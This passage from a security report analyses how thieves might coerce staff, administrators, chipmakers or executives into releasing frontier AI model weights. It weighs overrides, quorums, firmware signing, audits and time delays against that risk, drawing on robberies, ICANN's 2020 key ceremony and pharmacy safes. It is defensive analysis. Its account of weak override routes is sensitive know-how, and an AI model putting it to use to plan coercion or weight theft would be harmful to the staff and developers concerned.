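The Securitas robbery in Kent, England, was a tiger kidnapping, like the one at Northern Bank. Men posing as police officers stopped the depot's manager, Colin Dixon, on his way home, while others took his wife and child. Dixon helped the gang get into the depot, where they tied up the staff at gunpoint and loaded about £53 million into a lorry. They left an even larger sum behind only because the lorry was full.

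Everyone at the depot survived, and it is hard to see what Dixon should have done differently. An employee had also helped the gang by secretly filming inside the building, and a jury later convicted him. A company that investigated only the manager's behaviour would have missed this employee's role.

Two guards at the Green Vault, a museum of royal treasures in Dresden, watched on camera as thieves smashed a display case with an axe. The guards, who were unarmed, called the police, as the museum's rules required. A police car arrived about five minutes later, after the thieves had left. Prosecutors investigated whether guards had reacted properly, but the five men a court convicted in 2023 were all outsiders.

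The guards at the Louvre in Paris were closer to the danger in October 2025, when two thieves came through a window of the Apollo Gallery during opening hours and threatened staff with power tools. These guards also followed the rules, moving visitors out and raising the alarm. The thieves spent less than four minutes inside and took jewels worth about €88 million. An official inquiry found that the thieves got away about 30 seconds before the police and security staff could have caught them.

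Both museum thefts seem to have succeeded more because the display cases held for less time than the police needed to arrive (the delay sum from earlier in this report) than because of a lack of courage, which some commentators blamed. If the Louvre's cases had held for another minute, the theft might have failed even with the guards behaving the same way. Both museums put people's safety first, which is a reasonable policy as long as the barriers can hold until the police arrive.

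At the Y-12 site in Tennessee, where the US stores uranium for nuclear weapons, the guards were armed and had orders to fight. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the wall of the uranium store. They painted slogans on it and hit it with hammers. The Department of Energy's inspector general found that an important camera had been broken for months, that guards had grown used to false alarms, and that some who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance work. No one had threatened the guards. Even a site that spends heavily on guards who are willing to die for it can fail because they aren't paying attention.

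RAND cites a Chicago data centre robbery in which attackers incapacitated a guard before the guard could decide whether to comply. Victims in 56 of Luckenbill's cases also had no chance to decide.

#### People who resisted

In November 2007, two armed groups attacked Pelindaba, a nuclear research centre near Pretoria, South Africa, that held hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. One group got past an electric fence and spent about 45 minutes inside the perimeter without meeting the security force. They entered an emergency control room, where they found Anton Gerber, an emergency officer, and his colleague Ria Meiring. Gerber fought them and they shot him in the chest, while Meiring telephoned for help. The intruders fled, and Gerber survived. Elsewhere on the site, a guard exchanged fire with the second group, which also left.

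Gerber was not part of the security force, but he resisted at great risk while the security staff were elsewhere. Meiring's phone call may have mattered as much as the fight. We can't learn much from this case about how guards respond to coercion, though, because only one guard is known to have met the attackers. Some experts also suspected inside help because the intruders knew how to get past the fence, but no court has convicted anyone, and it isn't clear that the intruders wanted the uranium.

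At the Louvre, a member of staff stopped the thieves from burning the truck they had used to reach the window, which preserved evidence but didn't save the jewels. Asking staff to protect evidence once thieves are leaving may be more realistic than asking them to block the thieves.

Lopp describes two people who successfully defied attackers who wanted their cryptocurrency. One was a woman in Houston, Texas, who happened to be on the phone to her husband when armed men broke in. He was in another part of the property and got his gun. When the men came towards him, he started shooting and they ran away. Lopp stresses how lucky this was and warns that "a gun is not magic". The husband had warning, a few moments to prepare and some distance from the attackers. A well-designed site gives its responders the same advantages.

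The other was a man in New York whose captors tortured him for two or three weeks. According to Lopp, he gave them nothing and eventually escaped. The formula would not have predicted this. He may have believed that his captors would kill him once they had the money, so complying would not keep him safe. But a security plan can't depend on finding people who would resist as he did.

### Whether training changes the answer

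Most of this evidence is about civilians who had not been trained to resist. Some guards may fight, since soldiers and police officers regularly face people who are trying to kill them. The crews who defend US nuclear plants win nearly all their force-on-force exercises, although nobody's life is at risk in them.

There are few reliable figures on how many soldiers fire their weapons in combat. In 1947 the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen did so in a typical battle. Military trainers quoted this for decades, until later historians found little evidence that he had collected the data to support it. We don't have a trustworthy replacement that a company could use to estimate what share of its guards would shoot.

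Training doesn't guarantee that people will act. In May 2022, 376 law enforcement officers went to a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman was killing children, but they took 77 minutes to confront him. Confused leadership was a large part of the problem, so fear alone doesn't explain the delay. Still, the officers were armed, far outnumbered the gunman, and had children to save. A guard might reasonably feel less urgency about protecting servers that hold model weights.

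What guards train for also matters. A guard who has practised shooting at attackers from behind cover hasn't practised responding to a photograph of a daughter tied to a chair, and shooting well doesn't lower the risk to her. The evidence from cryptocurrency holders is therefore a better guide to how even trained guards behave when their families are threatened, while nuclear exercises are a better guide to how they behave in an open assault.

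### The record at AI companies

No one is publicly known to have obtained the weights of a frontier model by threatening a guard or key-holder. RAND counts two leaks, of models from Meta and Mistral. Both seem to have come from people who already had permission to use the models, and there is no sign that anyone threatened those people.

A few years without a known case can't rule out coerced thefts of model weights. If five companies had each held weights worth stealing for four years, that would make 20 company-years without a known case. Even if every case became public, the true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent per company per year, using a 95 per cent confidence limit. If only two in 11 cases became public, the、share reported to police in Ordekian and colleagues' interviews, the limit would rise to about 0.8 cases per company per year. These limits don't show that such thefts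 are happening, and a stolen frontier model might be hard to keep secret for long.

In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI employee for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, according to The Hacker News' *Physical Security* page. The charge concerns recorded conversations, not weights, and nothing public suggests that anyone had coerced the employee. If the allegation is true, someone was willing to take a physical risk inside a leading AI company to get its secrets. Collusion and coercion are hard to tell apart from outside, because an employee under threat might do the same thing and be too frightened to explain why.

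### Studies and exercises that would settle more

The easiest thing to test is whether a distant approver would stop a coerced colleague. A developer could have engineers submit requests like those a coercer might dictate, with a plausible reason and some time pressure, and count how many approvers refuse. Staff would agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests, and nobody would need to be frightened. If 30 approvers in a row refused, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 10 per cent of such requests would get through, compared with the half assumed in the earlier calculation about approvals.

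Testing guards is harder, because an ethical experiment can't make them believe they are about to die. Actors could stage a raid on guards who had consented months before, with a word that stops the exercise. The guards would be less afraid than in a real raid, so the results would probably overstate their courage. Comparisons between groups could still be informative. A company could choose at random which guards practise a duress code every month and which only read about it, then compare how many in each group manage to use it. If practice raised the share from 50 to 80 per cent, about 40 guards in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

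Banks and cash-transport companies hold much of the evidence that researchers need, including footage of robberies that failed. They have changed their instructions to guards at different times and in different places, so researchers could compare similar sites before and after a change. This would remove much of the selection problem, because the guards would be following new orders instead of choosing which robbers to resist. The companies might refuse to share the footage, particularly if it showed that their policy had put staff in danger.

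AI companies could also report threats against their staff to a confidential register run by an organisation outside the industry. The register would need to include threats that failed and favours that only later turned into blackmail, since newspapers rarely cover these cases. Its rules would also have to guarantee that nobody could lose their job for reporting a threat, because otherwise a blackmailed engineer would have as much reason to hide the threat from the register as from their employer.

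## Who could still be forced to change the rules

If most people under threat comply, the security of the weights depends on approval rules, output caps and hardware. Somebody can usually change those controls. An override is any procedure for bypassing or changing a control, whether in an emergency, for maintenance or to recover from a mistake. A coercer who can't get the weights from a guard or an engineer may look for whoever holds the override.

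Technical controls may therefore only move the power to release the weights to people further away. That could still be a big improvement if those people are hard to find or can't act quickly.

### The people behind an output cap

Suppose a device at the edge of a data centre limits outgoing data to 25 kilobits per second. The engineers who use the servers can't change the limit, but several other people could get around it.

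| Person | What they can change | What could restrain them |
|---|---|---|
| Network administrator | The device's settings | A cap built into a cable or chip, which has no settings |
| Identity administrator | Who counts as an approver | A rule that existing approvers must agree |
| Backup administrator | Which old copies and settings the site restores | The same cap and approvals for every copy |
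| Incident manager | Whether emergency rules apply | Emergency rules that leave the cap alone |
| Technician, often a cloud company's employee | The cables and the device itself | Two-person integrity and frequent inspections |
| Employee of the device's maker | The firmware, the built-in software that enforces the cap | A second signature from the developer |
| Chief executive | Who holds the developer's jobs, and what orders they get | Someone outside the company who must agree |

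A cap built into a cable is harder to override than one in software, because someone has to go into the building and replace the cable. An administrator at home can't do that, so the coercer has to deal with the guards again. RAND also wants every connection at SL4 to pass through a simple chip that can't run arbitrary programs. The chip could be reconfigurable or, for connections that rarely change, have a design fixed at the factory. The fixed chip is safer against coercion, but if it has a fault, someone has to replace it.

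Another company may control the list of approvers. In 2022, hackers got into Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's suppliers. According to RAND, this gave them access to 366 companies.

A developer can't solve the problem by choosing administrators whom nobody could pressure, because ordinary background checks can't identify who is susceptible to coercion, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. Security plans may also leave administrators out. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models an AI lab that has output limits and multi-party access but isn't designed to withstand states or sophisticated insiders, which probably include an administrator who can rewrite the access rules.

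### Whoever signs the firmware

The SL5 Task Force's draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, would require an AI accelerator to accept only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, even if an attacker fully controls its host computer. Nobody at the developer, including a threatened administrator, could then install a version that leaks the weights. But according to the draft, firmware also "implements all other security mechanisms", including memory isolation and attestation. Whoever can sign new firmware can therefore switch these off.

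The person who could still be forced to change the rules works for the chipmaker, perhaps thousands of miles from the data centre. That puts them out of reach of most gangs, but distance is less of an obstacle to a state. The chipmaker's signing key may also be worth more to a state than any one developer's credentials, because many customers use the same chips. RAND warns that governments may compel suppliers by law or make secret agreements with them. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the secrets of dozens of countries for decades.

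The chip could require a second signature from the developer, so coercing the chipmaker alone would not be enough. It could also erase its keys whenever the firmware changes. The new version would then have to request the key from an off-site service, which could refuse any version it didn't recognise.

Apple went further with the HSMs that protect customers' backed-up passwords. In its platform security guide, Apple says it has destroyed the access cards that allowed anyone to change the firmware, and that any attempt to alter it makes the HSMs delete their private key. Threatening an Apple executive would therefore achieve little, because no employee could carry out the order. The drawback is that mistakes are permanent. After ten failed attempts to recover a customer's passwords, the HSMs destroy the record, and Apple presumably couldn't fix a flaw in the firmware without setting up new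 HSMs. An AI accelerator has a much more complicated job and probably needs more frequent updates, so a chipmaker would take a bigger risk by destroying its cards.

For network links between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers. A coercer who got one manufacturer to weaken its product would still have to get past the other manufacturer's device. This protects less if both manufacturers answer to the same government. This approach is also hard to apply to accelerators, because the weights have to be readable on whichever chip is running them.

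### Executives, investors and cloud companies

A chief executive without credentials for the weights may still be the most useful person to threaten, because they can give orders to people who have them. The executive can also dismiss an administrator who refuses and appoint one who will obey.

Investors can apply pressure more gently. RAND describes how an adversary could make an investment or grant that looks innocent, then use it as leverage. The investor might promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access to the company's systems, such as through the partner's software. Employees would approve each step in good faith, so they would have no reason to use a duress code, and the company might never realise that anyone had compromised it.

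RAND wants developers at SL4 to vet investors and others in positions of influence. It suggests borrowing from the US government's guidelines on foreign ownership and control, although officials wrote these for a different purpose.

Two other SL4 measures would restrain executives directly. The security team would get "unreasonable" power to refuse requests, including a veto over decisions about products and networks. Employees would get clear instructions on where to report suspected illegitimate access, including outside the company. RAND gives the example of reporting to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

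The veto offers little protection if its holder can easily be dismissed. A developer could strengthen it by requiring the board's consent before the chief executive can dismiss the head of security. Reporting coercion to the FBI could help against a foreign state or a gang, but hardly against the US government.

A coercer could also threaten a cloud company's executives and administrators. The company's staff can enter the server rooms, replace equipment and restart machines. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the isolation it wants at SL4, though a more specialised service might. Confidential computing reduces what administrators can read, but technicians can still get physically close to the chips.

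### Five questions about every override

A developer can ask the same questions about each override:

- How many people does it need?
- Could a coercer reach them all together?
- How long does it take to have an effect?
- Who outside the company finds out?
- Can anyone reverse it before the weights leave?

The first question has to cover every route to the weights, because a coercer will choose the easiest. If *k* is the number of people each route needs, the number that matters is

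*k*(effective) = min(*k*(release), *k*(reset), *k*(firmware), *k*(backup), …).

Telling outsiders is useful only if they have time to act. If a change takes effect after *W* hours, outsiders learn of it after *N* hours, and they need *V* hours to cancel it, they can stop it only if

*N* + *V* < *W*.

An auditor who gets a report the next morning can't stop a change that takes effect in ten minutes.

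### A quorum that one administrator can reset

A developer might release weights only if three of five approvers, who live in different cities, agree. This arrangement is weaker than it looks if one administrator can reset the list of approvers alone, a power the developer might grant because approvers leave and lose their security keys.

Suppose a coercer has an independent 10 per cent chance of controlling each person. The quorum alone would fail about 0.9 per cent of the time, as calculated earlier. The administrator gives the coercer another route, and the chance that at least one works is

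1 − (1 − 0.0086) × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 10.8 per cent.

This is slightly worse than having a single key-holder and no quorum.

To repair the site, the developer appoints two trustees who work for another company in another country, and changes the reset as follows.

| Question | Original reset | Repaired reset |
|---|---|---|
| How many people? | One administrator | Three approvers and one trustee |
| Can a coercer reach them together? | Yes, at one desk | No, they are in several cities and two countries |
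| How long does it take? | Ten minutes | 72 hours |
| Who outside finds out? | Nobody | Both trustees, immediately |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Only if someone happens to notice | Any approver or trustee can cancel it during the wait |

Anyone who can use the repaired reset already controls enough approvers to release the weights, so the reset no longer makes theft easier. The coercer's chance of success falls back to about 0.9 per cent.

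The developer also needs a plan in case three approvers lose their keys at once. The two remaining approvers and both trustees could together appoint replacements after 30 days. On the same assumptions, this arrangement adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk. A single approver who suspected a threat could suspend a colleague immediately, as long as a release still needed three approvals.

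The repair would fail if someone could restore a backup of the old rules, which let the administrator reset the list. An HSM can prevent this by numbering each version of the rules and refusing any version older than the current one.

The chief executive could also ignore the reset and order three approvers to release the weights. To prevent that, the trustees would need notice of every release and time to refuse it.

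RAND's published measures include parts of this fix, such as a 24-hour review of changes to access code. A developer could sensibly apply the same wait to changes to firmware, backups and lists of approvers.

Reviewers also need a record that the administrator can't alter. At SL4, RAND wants logs sent over a one-way link to a separate network, so that a coerced administrator can't erase them. It also wants an alert whenever a logged communication doesn't fit a small set of well-understood patterns. Whoever receives the alert should preferably work somewhere the coercer is unlikely to reach.

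### How ICANN changed its own quorum

In 2020, the organisation that manages the internet's root key rewrote its quorum rule in an emergency, when the pandemic kept the outside volunteers at home.

ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) shows who had the power to change the rule. An internal committee revised the procedures on 6 April, and ICANN's board authorised the new plan ten days later. The plan had four options, ranging from an ordinary ceremony to suspending the signing of the root zone. The president of PTI, the affiliate that runs the ceremonies, could switch to using only American volunteers. ICANN's president could then choose a ceremony with only staff and contractors present, and only the board could suspend signing.

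On a technical mailing list, Sergey Myasoedov warned that using the volunteers' credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the system. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, PTI's president, Davies (2020), replied that ICANN might have no choice, and that the volunteers would still watch remotely and could interrupt. Myasoedov then pointed out that staff could perform any operation with the key without the volunteers present. Davies answered that trust did not depend on the volunteers alone, since anyone could watch the ceremonies and an outside firm audited them.

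Myasoedov seems to have been right about who held the power. ICANN had the option of drilling open the boxes that held the volunteers' smartcards, so the volunteers' keys had never physically prevented the staff from acting. The keys did make acting without the volunteers slow and conspicuous. The safe whose lock failed that February took about 20 hours over two days to drill open, according to Davies's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*.

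Four volunteers handed over their credentials. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the credentials went separately to different employees in the Los Angeles area, and only seven people were in the facility for the ceremony. A coercer would still have had to find several employees, but they were all in the same area.

ICANN's override does well on most of the five questions. It took weeks. ICANN consulted the auditor, the volunteers and the company that maintains the root zone, and it notified a public mailing list of about 700 people. Its weakness is that everyone who could authorise the change belonged to the same organisation.

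This openness would protect AI weights less well than it protected the root key. If ICANN's staff had misused the key in front of an audience, network operators could have stopped trusting it. Nobody can make a stolen model stop working, so a developer needs both witnesses and a delay before the release.

ICANN also had a good reason to want an override, because it expected widespread failures across the internet from July 2020 if no ceremony took place. The company that runs the buildings couldn't use the key itself, but it could have caused the same failures by closing the buildings and keeping everyone else from using it. ICANN planned to appeal to the company's senior managers if that happened, and it had also asked the US government about special guidance to keep access open.

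### Emergencies and the real lock

Engineers want overrides because things break in ways nobody planned for. Google sells a service that blocks unapproved software from running on a customer's servers, but it includes an emergency bypass called "breakglass". Google's *Deploy only what you trust* explains that urgent fixes can't always go through the normal process. Google's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* says the system automatically records each use so that a security team can review it later.

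This is sensible for most software, because a company can withdraw a faulty program. A review after the weights have left is too late.

Google's protection for its users' data is closer to what an AI developer needs. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes controls that stop an employee acting alone from accessing that data without authorisation, whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of their account or was given access by mistake. The same controls should work against someone who coerces only one employee.

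Critics of overrides argue that a coercer will always use the emergency route, so the system is only as secure as its override. A coercer might even create the emergency. RAND describes how attackers could disrupt an important service in the hope that staff rushing to fix it will connect outside equipment to an isolated system. RAND's SL5 rule of putting security ahead of uptime would forbid staff from making that connection. Costly measures at SL4 and SL5 were the most controversial among RAND's experts.

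The critics are right about any override that releases weights, but few emergencies require one. Emergency rules could let staff repair a crashed server or shut down a model without letting them change the output cap, the encryption keys or the list of approvers. If the device that enforces the cap breaks, staff can replace it with a spare that has the same limit.

The hardest case is a site that is about to flood or be captured by an army, where the developer might want to move the weights within hours. If the developer already has an encrypted backup elsewhere, it can abandon the site.

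### What an outside audit could show

An auditor could list every override and work out the smallest number of people who could together release the weights. The developer could publish that number but not the names, because the names would be useful to a coercer.

Reviewers need to test the system as well as check its documents. RAND wants outside testers to have employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. The testers could place a harmless file the size of the weights on the protected servers and ask an administrator who has agreed to the test to get it out by any means available. If the administrator succeeds alone, the effective quorum is one person, even if the written policy requires more.

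RAND also recommends software that constantly tries to contact the internet from inside the protected system. Many classified government networks run such tests. One expert told RAND that they had about 300 unintended connections a year, so even careful organisations evidently have routes to the internet that they don't know about.

A standard audit checks whether staff followed the procedures, so it can miss the power to change them. In 2020, for example, ICANN's committee rewrote the procedures, and staff then followed the new ones. Auditors of an AI company should therefore also examine who can rewrite the rules and how quickly.

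Hardware is harder to check. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerator chips before accepting a batch, including checking that they reject unsigned code. If 300 randomly chosen chips all passed, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the batch were faulty. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, nearly 1,000 could still be faulty. The test also couldn't detect a malicious update signed later by a coerced employee of the chipmaker, because the signature would be genuine.

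To assess that danger, an auditor would have to visit the chipmaker and find out how many people it takes to sign an update. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to write security requirements into their contracts with chipmakers. These could include a right to inspect the signing process. A small developer may lack the bargaining power to get that right, but several developers asking together might get it.

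The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice at frontier AI organisations falls short of SL5. For now, an audit would be most useful for deciding which overrides a developer should fix first.

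## Whether these controls make threatened people safer

A control can protect the weights and still put people in danger. If an attacker threatens an engineer who cannot release the weights, the attacker might give up, or might hurt the engineer to find out whether they really can't.

### Why being unable to comply can protect people

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument that people can be safer if they lack the power to do what an attacker wants. People make threats to change what someone else does, so threatening someone who can't comply is pointless. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling gave the example of trucks with signs reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". He thought time locks on bank vaults served much the same purpose.

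The essay became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), where he made a similar point about secret ballots. A secret ballot protects voters who fear coercion, though it is a nuisance to those who want to sell their votes, because the buyer can't check how they voted. He also noted that assigning watchmen in random pairs protects them from threats, presumably because an attacker can't tell in advance whom to threaten.

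The attacker has to know about these controls before making the threat. A robber who learns about the truck's lock after pulling out a gun has already taken much of the risk and may carry on. In discussing people who seem too ignorant or obstinate to respond to a threat, Schelling warned that if the attacker isn't persuaded and goes ahead, "both sides lose".

### What the attacker will do

Suppose an engineer really can't release the weights. What happens next depends on whether the attacker believes it.

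| | Attacker threatens | Attacker leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the engineer is unable | Attacker takes a risk for nothing, and the engineer is in some danger | Nobody gets hurt |
| Doubts it | Attacker gets nothing, but may use violence as a test | Nobody gets hurt, though the attacker may regret not trying |

An attacker who cares only about the gain would make the threat if

*bV* > *C*,

where *b* is the chance, in the attacker's opinion, that the engineer can release the weights, *V* is what the weights are worth to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of the attempt, including the risk of prison. If a gang could sell the weights for $10 million and the attempt cost it $1 million, it would stay away unless it thought the chance was above 10 per cent. But if a state valued the weights at $1 billion and faced the same cost, a chance of just over one in 1,000 would be enough. The more valuable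 the weights, the more completely a developer has to convince attackers that its staff can't release them.

Attackers' doubt about whether an engineer can comply also affects how long the violence lasts. Suppose a gang initially believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the engineer can comply, and that anyone able to comply has an 80 per cent chance of giving in during each hour of violence. After an hour without success, the gang should put the chance that the engineer can comply at 17 per cent, and after two hours at 4 per cent. If the gang gives up below 10 per cent, the engineer suffers for two hours, whereas a gang that started at 9 per cent would not attack at all.

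Real attackers may be much slower to change their minds. In France, men tortured the father of a supposed cryptocurrency trader for 16 hours.

Whether key-holders as a group become safer depends on how many attacks the controls prevent. Let *h*₁ be the chance that an attacker seriously hurts a victim who can comply, *h*₂ the chance for a victim who can't, and *d* the share of attacks that the controls deter. Key-holders are safer if

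(1 − *d*) × *h*₂ < *h*₁.

If *h*₁ is 5 per cent and *h*₂ is 20 per cent, the controls have to deter more than 75 per cent of attacks to make threatened people safer. *h*₁ is above zero because compliance isn't perfectly safe either. Schelling described a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner, but neither can find a way to guarantee that the prisoner won't inform the police.

### Publicity and outside checks

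Schelling pointed out that true claims are easier to prove than false ones, because an honest person can call on a reputable doctor or show audited accounts. An AI developer could similarly publish an outside audit showing that no employee can release the weights or shorten a delay. A kidnapper who has spent months planning would see a sign at the data centre too late, so the company should repeat the audit's finding wherever an attacker might research its staff.

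A developer's claim that its staff can't release the weights also has to be true. If some developers say this but secretly keep an override, an attacker who finds out will have reason to doubt other developers who say the same. The attacker could then hurt engineers who are telling the truth.

A developer can publicize what its staff are unable to do and still follow RAND's advice to keep details of the security system secret, as long as it doesn't reveal how the system works or who the approvers are.

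Keeping the names secret protects approvers but can endanger their colleagues. If five of 1,000 engineers can approve a release, an attacker choosing at random has a 0.5 per cent chance of picking an approver. That chance is far too low to justify an attack by the gang in the example, but not by the state. An attacker who guesses from job titles might choose somebody senior who has no access and can't prove it. The public statement should therefore cover everyone, including the chief executive.

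Controls can also shift the danger to whoever can override them. Schelling imagined a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The bet strengthens the buyer's position, but the seller can then bargain with the third party for the buyer's release. A person who can override a control is in the same position as that third party. Schelling thought the bet would hold better if the third party was hard to reach, or if there were several. That supports having many distant approvers, though each of them could still be threatened.

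### When victims can't prove they obeyed

Duress signals and decoys create a different danger, because an attacker who knows about them can't be sure that the victim has complied. VeraCrypt, a disk-encryption program, lets users hide a second encrypted volume inside the first, each with its own password. Under threat, a user can give up the outer volume's password and deny that there is another. But a user who never created a hidden volume can't prove it, and an attacker who suspects one may keep hurting someone who has told the truth.

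Victims can prove that they handed over the real thing more easily with model weights than with private documents, because the attacker can test the model and confirm that it is real, perhaps within hours. The same test would expose a decoy, so decoys are a bad idea while the attacker is still holding hostages. Victims would find it harder to prove that they had handed over the newest model, or that they hadn't sent a silent alarm.

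Schelling suggested that when nobody can observe whether someone has kept a bargain, the parties may have to tie it to something they can observe. For example, someone who bribes a voter in a secret election might pay only if their preferred candidate wins. A kidnapper could likewise keep a child hostage until the stolen model passes a test. Duress signals should therefore prompt a search for the hostages as well as protection for the weights.

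Attackers already expect alarms. The BC Pharmacy Association's *Pharmacy robberies* describes a robber in Vancouver who told staff he would shoot them if they touched the alarm. Staff gave him a bag of drugs and he left. An automatic alarm is safer in this respect, because the robber has no reason to threaten someone who can't stop it. The sign on Schelling's truck mentioned the alarm as well as the lock.

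A delay on every large transfer has the same advantage. The attacker can't blame the victim for a wait that applies to everybody, at least if the attacker knew about it beforehand.

### Time-delay safes in pharmacies

Some figures on how visible delays affect robbery come from Canadian pharmacies, which robbers target for opioids. A time-delay safe stays shut for a set period after someone enters the right combination. Staff can't speed it up even to fill an ordinary prescription, according to a pharmacist's account in Global News.

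British Columbia required time-delay safes in pharmacies from 15 September 2015, with a delay of at least five minutes. According to the College of Pharmacists of BC's *Time-delay safes across BC to reduce pharmacy robberies*, robbers used weapons in 92 per cent of the province's pharmacy robberies, and the average robbery took less than two minutes. The rules also required signs announcing the safes, so a robber could know about the wait before threatening anyone.

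*An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies* (Andresen, Mann and colleagues, 2019) compared monthly police figures from before and after the change, up to April 2017. Its models accounted for existing trends, and the fullest also accounted for the time of year. In Vancouver, robberies fell by 83 per cent in the full model and 94 per cent in a simpler one that kept only the statistically significant factors. In the rest of the Lower Mainland, the region around Vancouver, robberies did not drop suddenly but fell by about 20 per cent a month in the simpler model. The interior had a similar trend, but the evidence for it was weaker. Vancouver Island showed no detectable effect, possibly because it had few robberies to begin with.

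Other places reported large falls too. The counts for British Columbia come from the College of Pharmacists of BC's *DRUGSAFEBC UPDATE*, and those for Calgary from the Ontario Pharmacists Association's *Time delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (2023). Global News (2024) reported the Toronto police figures.

| Place | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 41 from January to 14 September 2015 | 5 in 2016 | College of Pharmacists of BC |
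| Calgary | 89 in 2021 | 14 after 1 July 2022 | Ontario Pharmacists Association |
| Toronto | 60 in the first part of 2023 | 10 in the same part of 2024 | Global News |

The Calgary comparison is misleading because one period is a whole year and the other is roughly half a year. At the 2021 rate, we would expect about 44 robberies in six months, so the fall was nearer 69 per cent than the 84 per cent calculated from the raw numbers. The Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Time-delayed safes are working* (2023) gives a total of 58 for 2022, which implies about 44 in the first half of that year and is consistent with this estimate.

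Authorities also tend to introduce rules like these after a bad year, when robberies might have fallen anyway. Toronto had 49 pharmacy robberies in 2021, 123 in 2022 and 94 in 2023, before the safes were in every pharmacy. But if 2024 followed 2023's seasonal pattern, the ten robberies early in the year would imply a total of about 16, well below even the 2021 figure.

Most of these numbers come from organisations that required or promoted the safes. The pharmacists' regulator paid for the study by Andresen and colleagues. One author worked for the regulator and another for the Vancouver police, though the researchers say the regulator had no role in the design or analysis. The rules also required cameras and motion sensors, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the safes. In Vancouver, robberies began to decline about a year before the rules took effect. The researchers attribute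 that early decline to an unusually high number of robberies in 2013.

We also don't know whether the robbers went elsewhere. Andresen and colleagues could not measure pharmacy burglaries, though they thought a shift to burglary was unlikely. They didn't examine whether the remaining robberies became more violent. The College of Pharmacists of BC says robbers didn't get the drugs where staff used the safe correctly, but it doesn't say what those robbers did to the staff.

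The falls in robberies are still large enough to suggest that staff became safer overall. After a 94 per cent fall, the remaining robberies would have to be almost 17 times as dangerous, on average, as before to leave staff worse off. The figure is about six times for a fall of 83 per cent and about three times for Calgary's 69 per cent.

A detective quoted by the Alberta College of Pharmacy said time-delayed safes deter robbers because every pharmacy has one and the public knows it. Ontario's rules also ban override codes and keys, according to Blue Line's *Time-delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented in all community pharmacies*. A robber therefore has no reason to demand one.

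This is good evidence that a visible delay can deter ordinary robbers, but much weaker evidence about people who want AI weights. Police told Andresen and colleagues that low-level drug dealers carry out many of the pharmacy robberies, and those dealers can get drugs in other ways. A kidnapper who wants weights can wait out a five-minute delay, and a state can wait for months.

### What employers owe their staff

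Employers have a legal duty to protect their staff. US federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, and regulators have applied this to violence. UK employers must ensure their employees' safety at work as far as is reasonably practicable. California, where several frontier AI companies have their headquarters, has since July 2024 required most employers to have a plan for preventing workplace violence, train their staff and keep a log of incidents.

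These laws fit a raid on an office better than a kidnapping at home, and a responsible developer would plan for both. California's law covers violence and threats in a place of employment, so it may not apply when a gang threatens an engineer's family at home, even if the engineer's job is the only reason for the threat.

An employee who obeys an armed robber will usually have a defence of duress against a charge of theft, if the threat was of imminent death or serious injury and there was no reasonable way to escape it. A threat to reveal an affair would not support this defence. The employee could still be dismissed, because most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, though courts make exceptions. In 1996 Washington State's Supreme Court ruled in favour of Kevin Gardner, whom the security company Loomis had dismissed for leaving his armoured truck, against its rules,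 to help a woman being chased by a man with a knife. The court decided that the public interest in saving a life outweighed the company's rule.

Punishing people who comply is also bad security. It would barely affect a guard's decision at gunpoint, but it would give the guard a reason to hide having complied. A developer could promise in writing that nobody will lose their job for obeying a threat of violence, as long as they report it as soon as it is safe. For blackmail, it could offer an amnesty to anyone who reports the first improper favour before doing a second. Someone would still have to investigate, because a willing accomplice could claim to have acted under threat. In the meantime, the developer could suspend the person's access and keep them on full pay.

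#### Guards for key-holders and their families

At SL5, RAND recommends that senior officials and people with access to sensitive materials have physical protection, such as security guards, and support from counterintelligence specialists. The aim is to make them "less likely to be threatened or extorted". The recommendation doesn't mention their families.

Guarding key-holders and their families would be expensive. Guarding one person around the clock takes just over four full-time guards, so 20 key-holders would need 84 guards, or $8.4 million a year if each guard costs $100,000. If every key-holder also has a partner and a child who need separate guards, the company needs 252 guards, at about $25 million a year. A large developer could afford this, but many families wouldn't want to live that way. Installing home alarms, removing addresses from public databases and setting up a private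 way to check that a child is safe would be less intrusive.

No company can guard an employee's relatives in a country whose government is making the threat. RAND cites reports that China has intimidated and coerced exiles around the world. For an engineer with parents in such a country, the best protection may be making it well known that the engineer cannot release anything alone.

In the SL5 Task Force's draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose checking the people they call custodians again every 13 months, requiring them to report foreign contacts and travel, and restricting what they do after leaving. The personnel controls don't include bodyguards or protection for families, and the draft leaves detailed safeguards to a separate document. Travel notices could help protect custodians if the company suspended their access during each trip and made that policy public, because a custodian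 detained at a border would then have no access to give up.

The vetting could also expose staff to blackmail. Thiergart and colleagues want staff to complete a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. Hackers based in China stole tens of millions of the government's SF-86 records, according to RAND. A blackmailer who obtained an AI company's files could learn which employees have debts or relatives abroad, so the company should protect the files almost as carefully as the weights.

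### Asking volunteers to accept the risk

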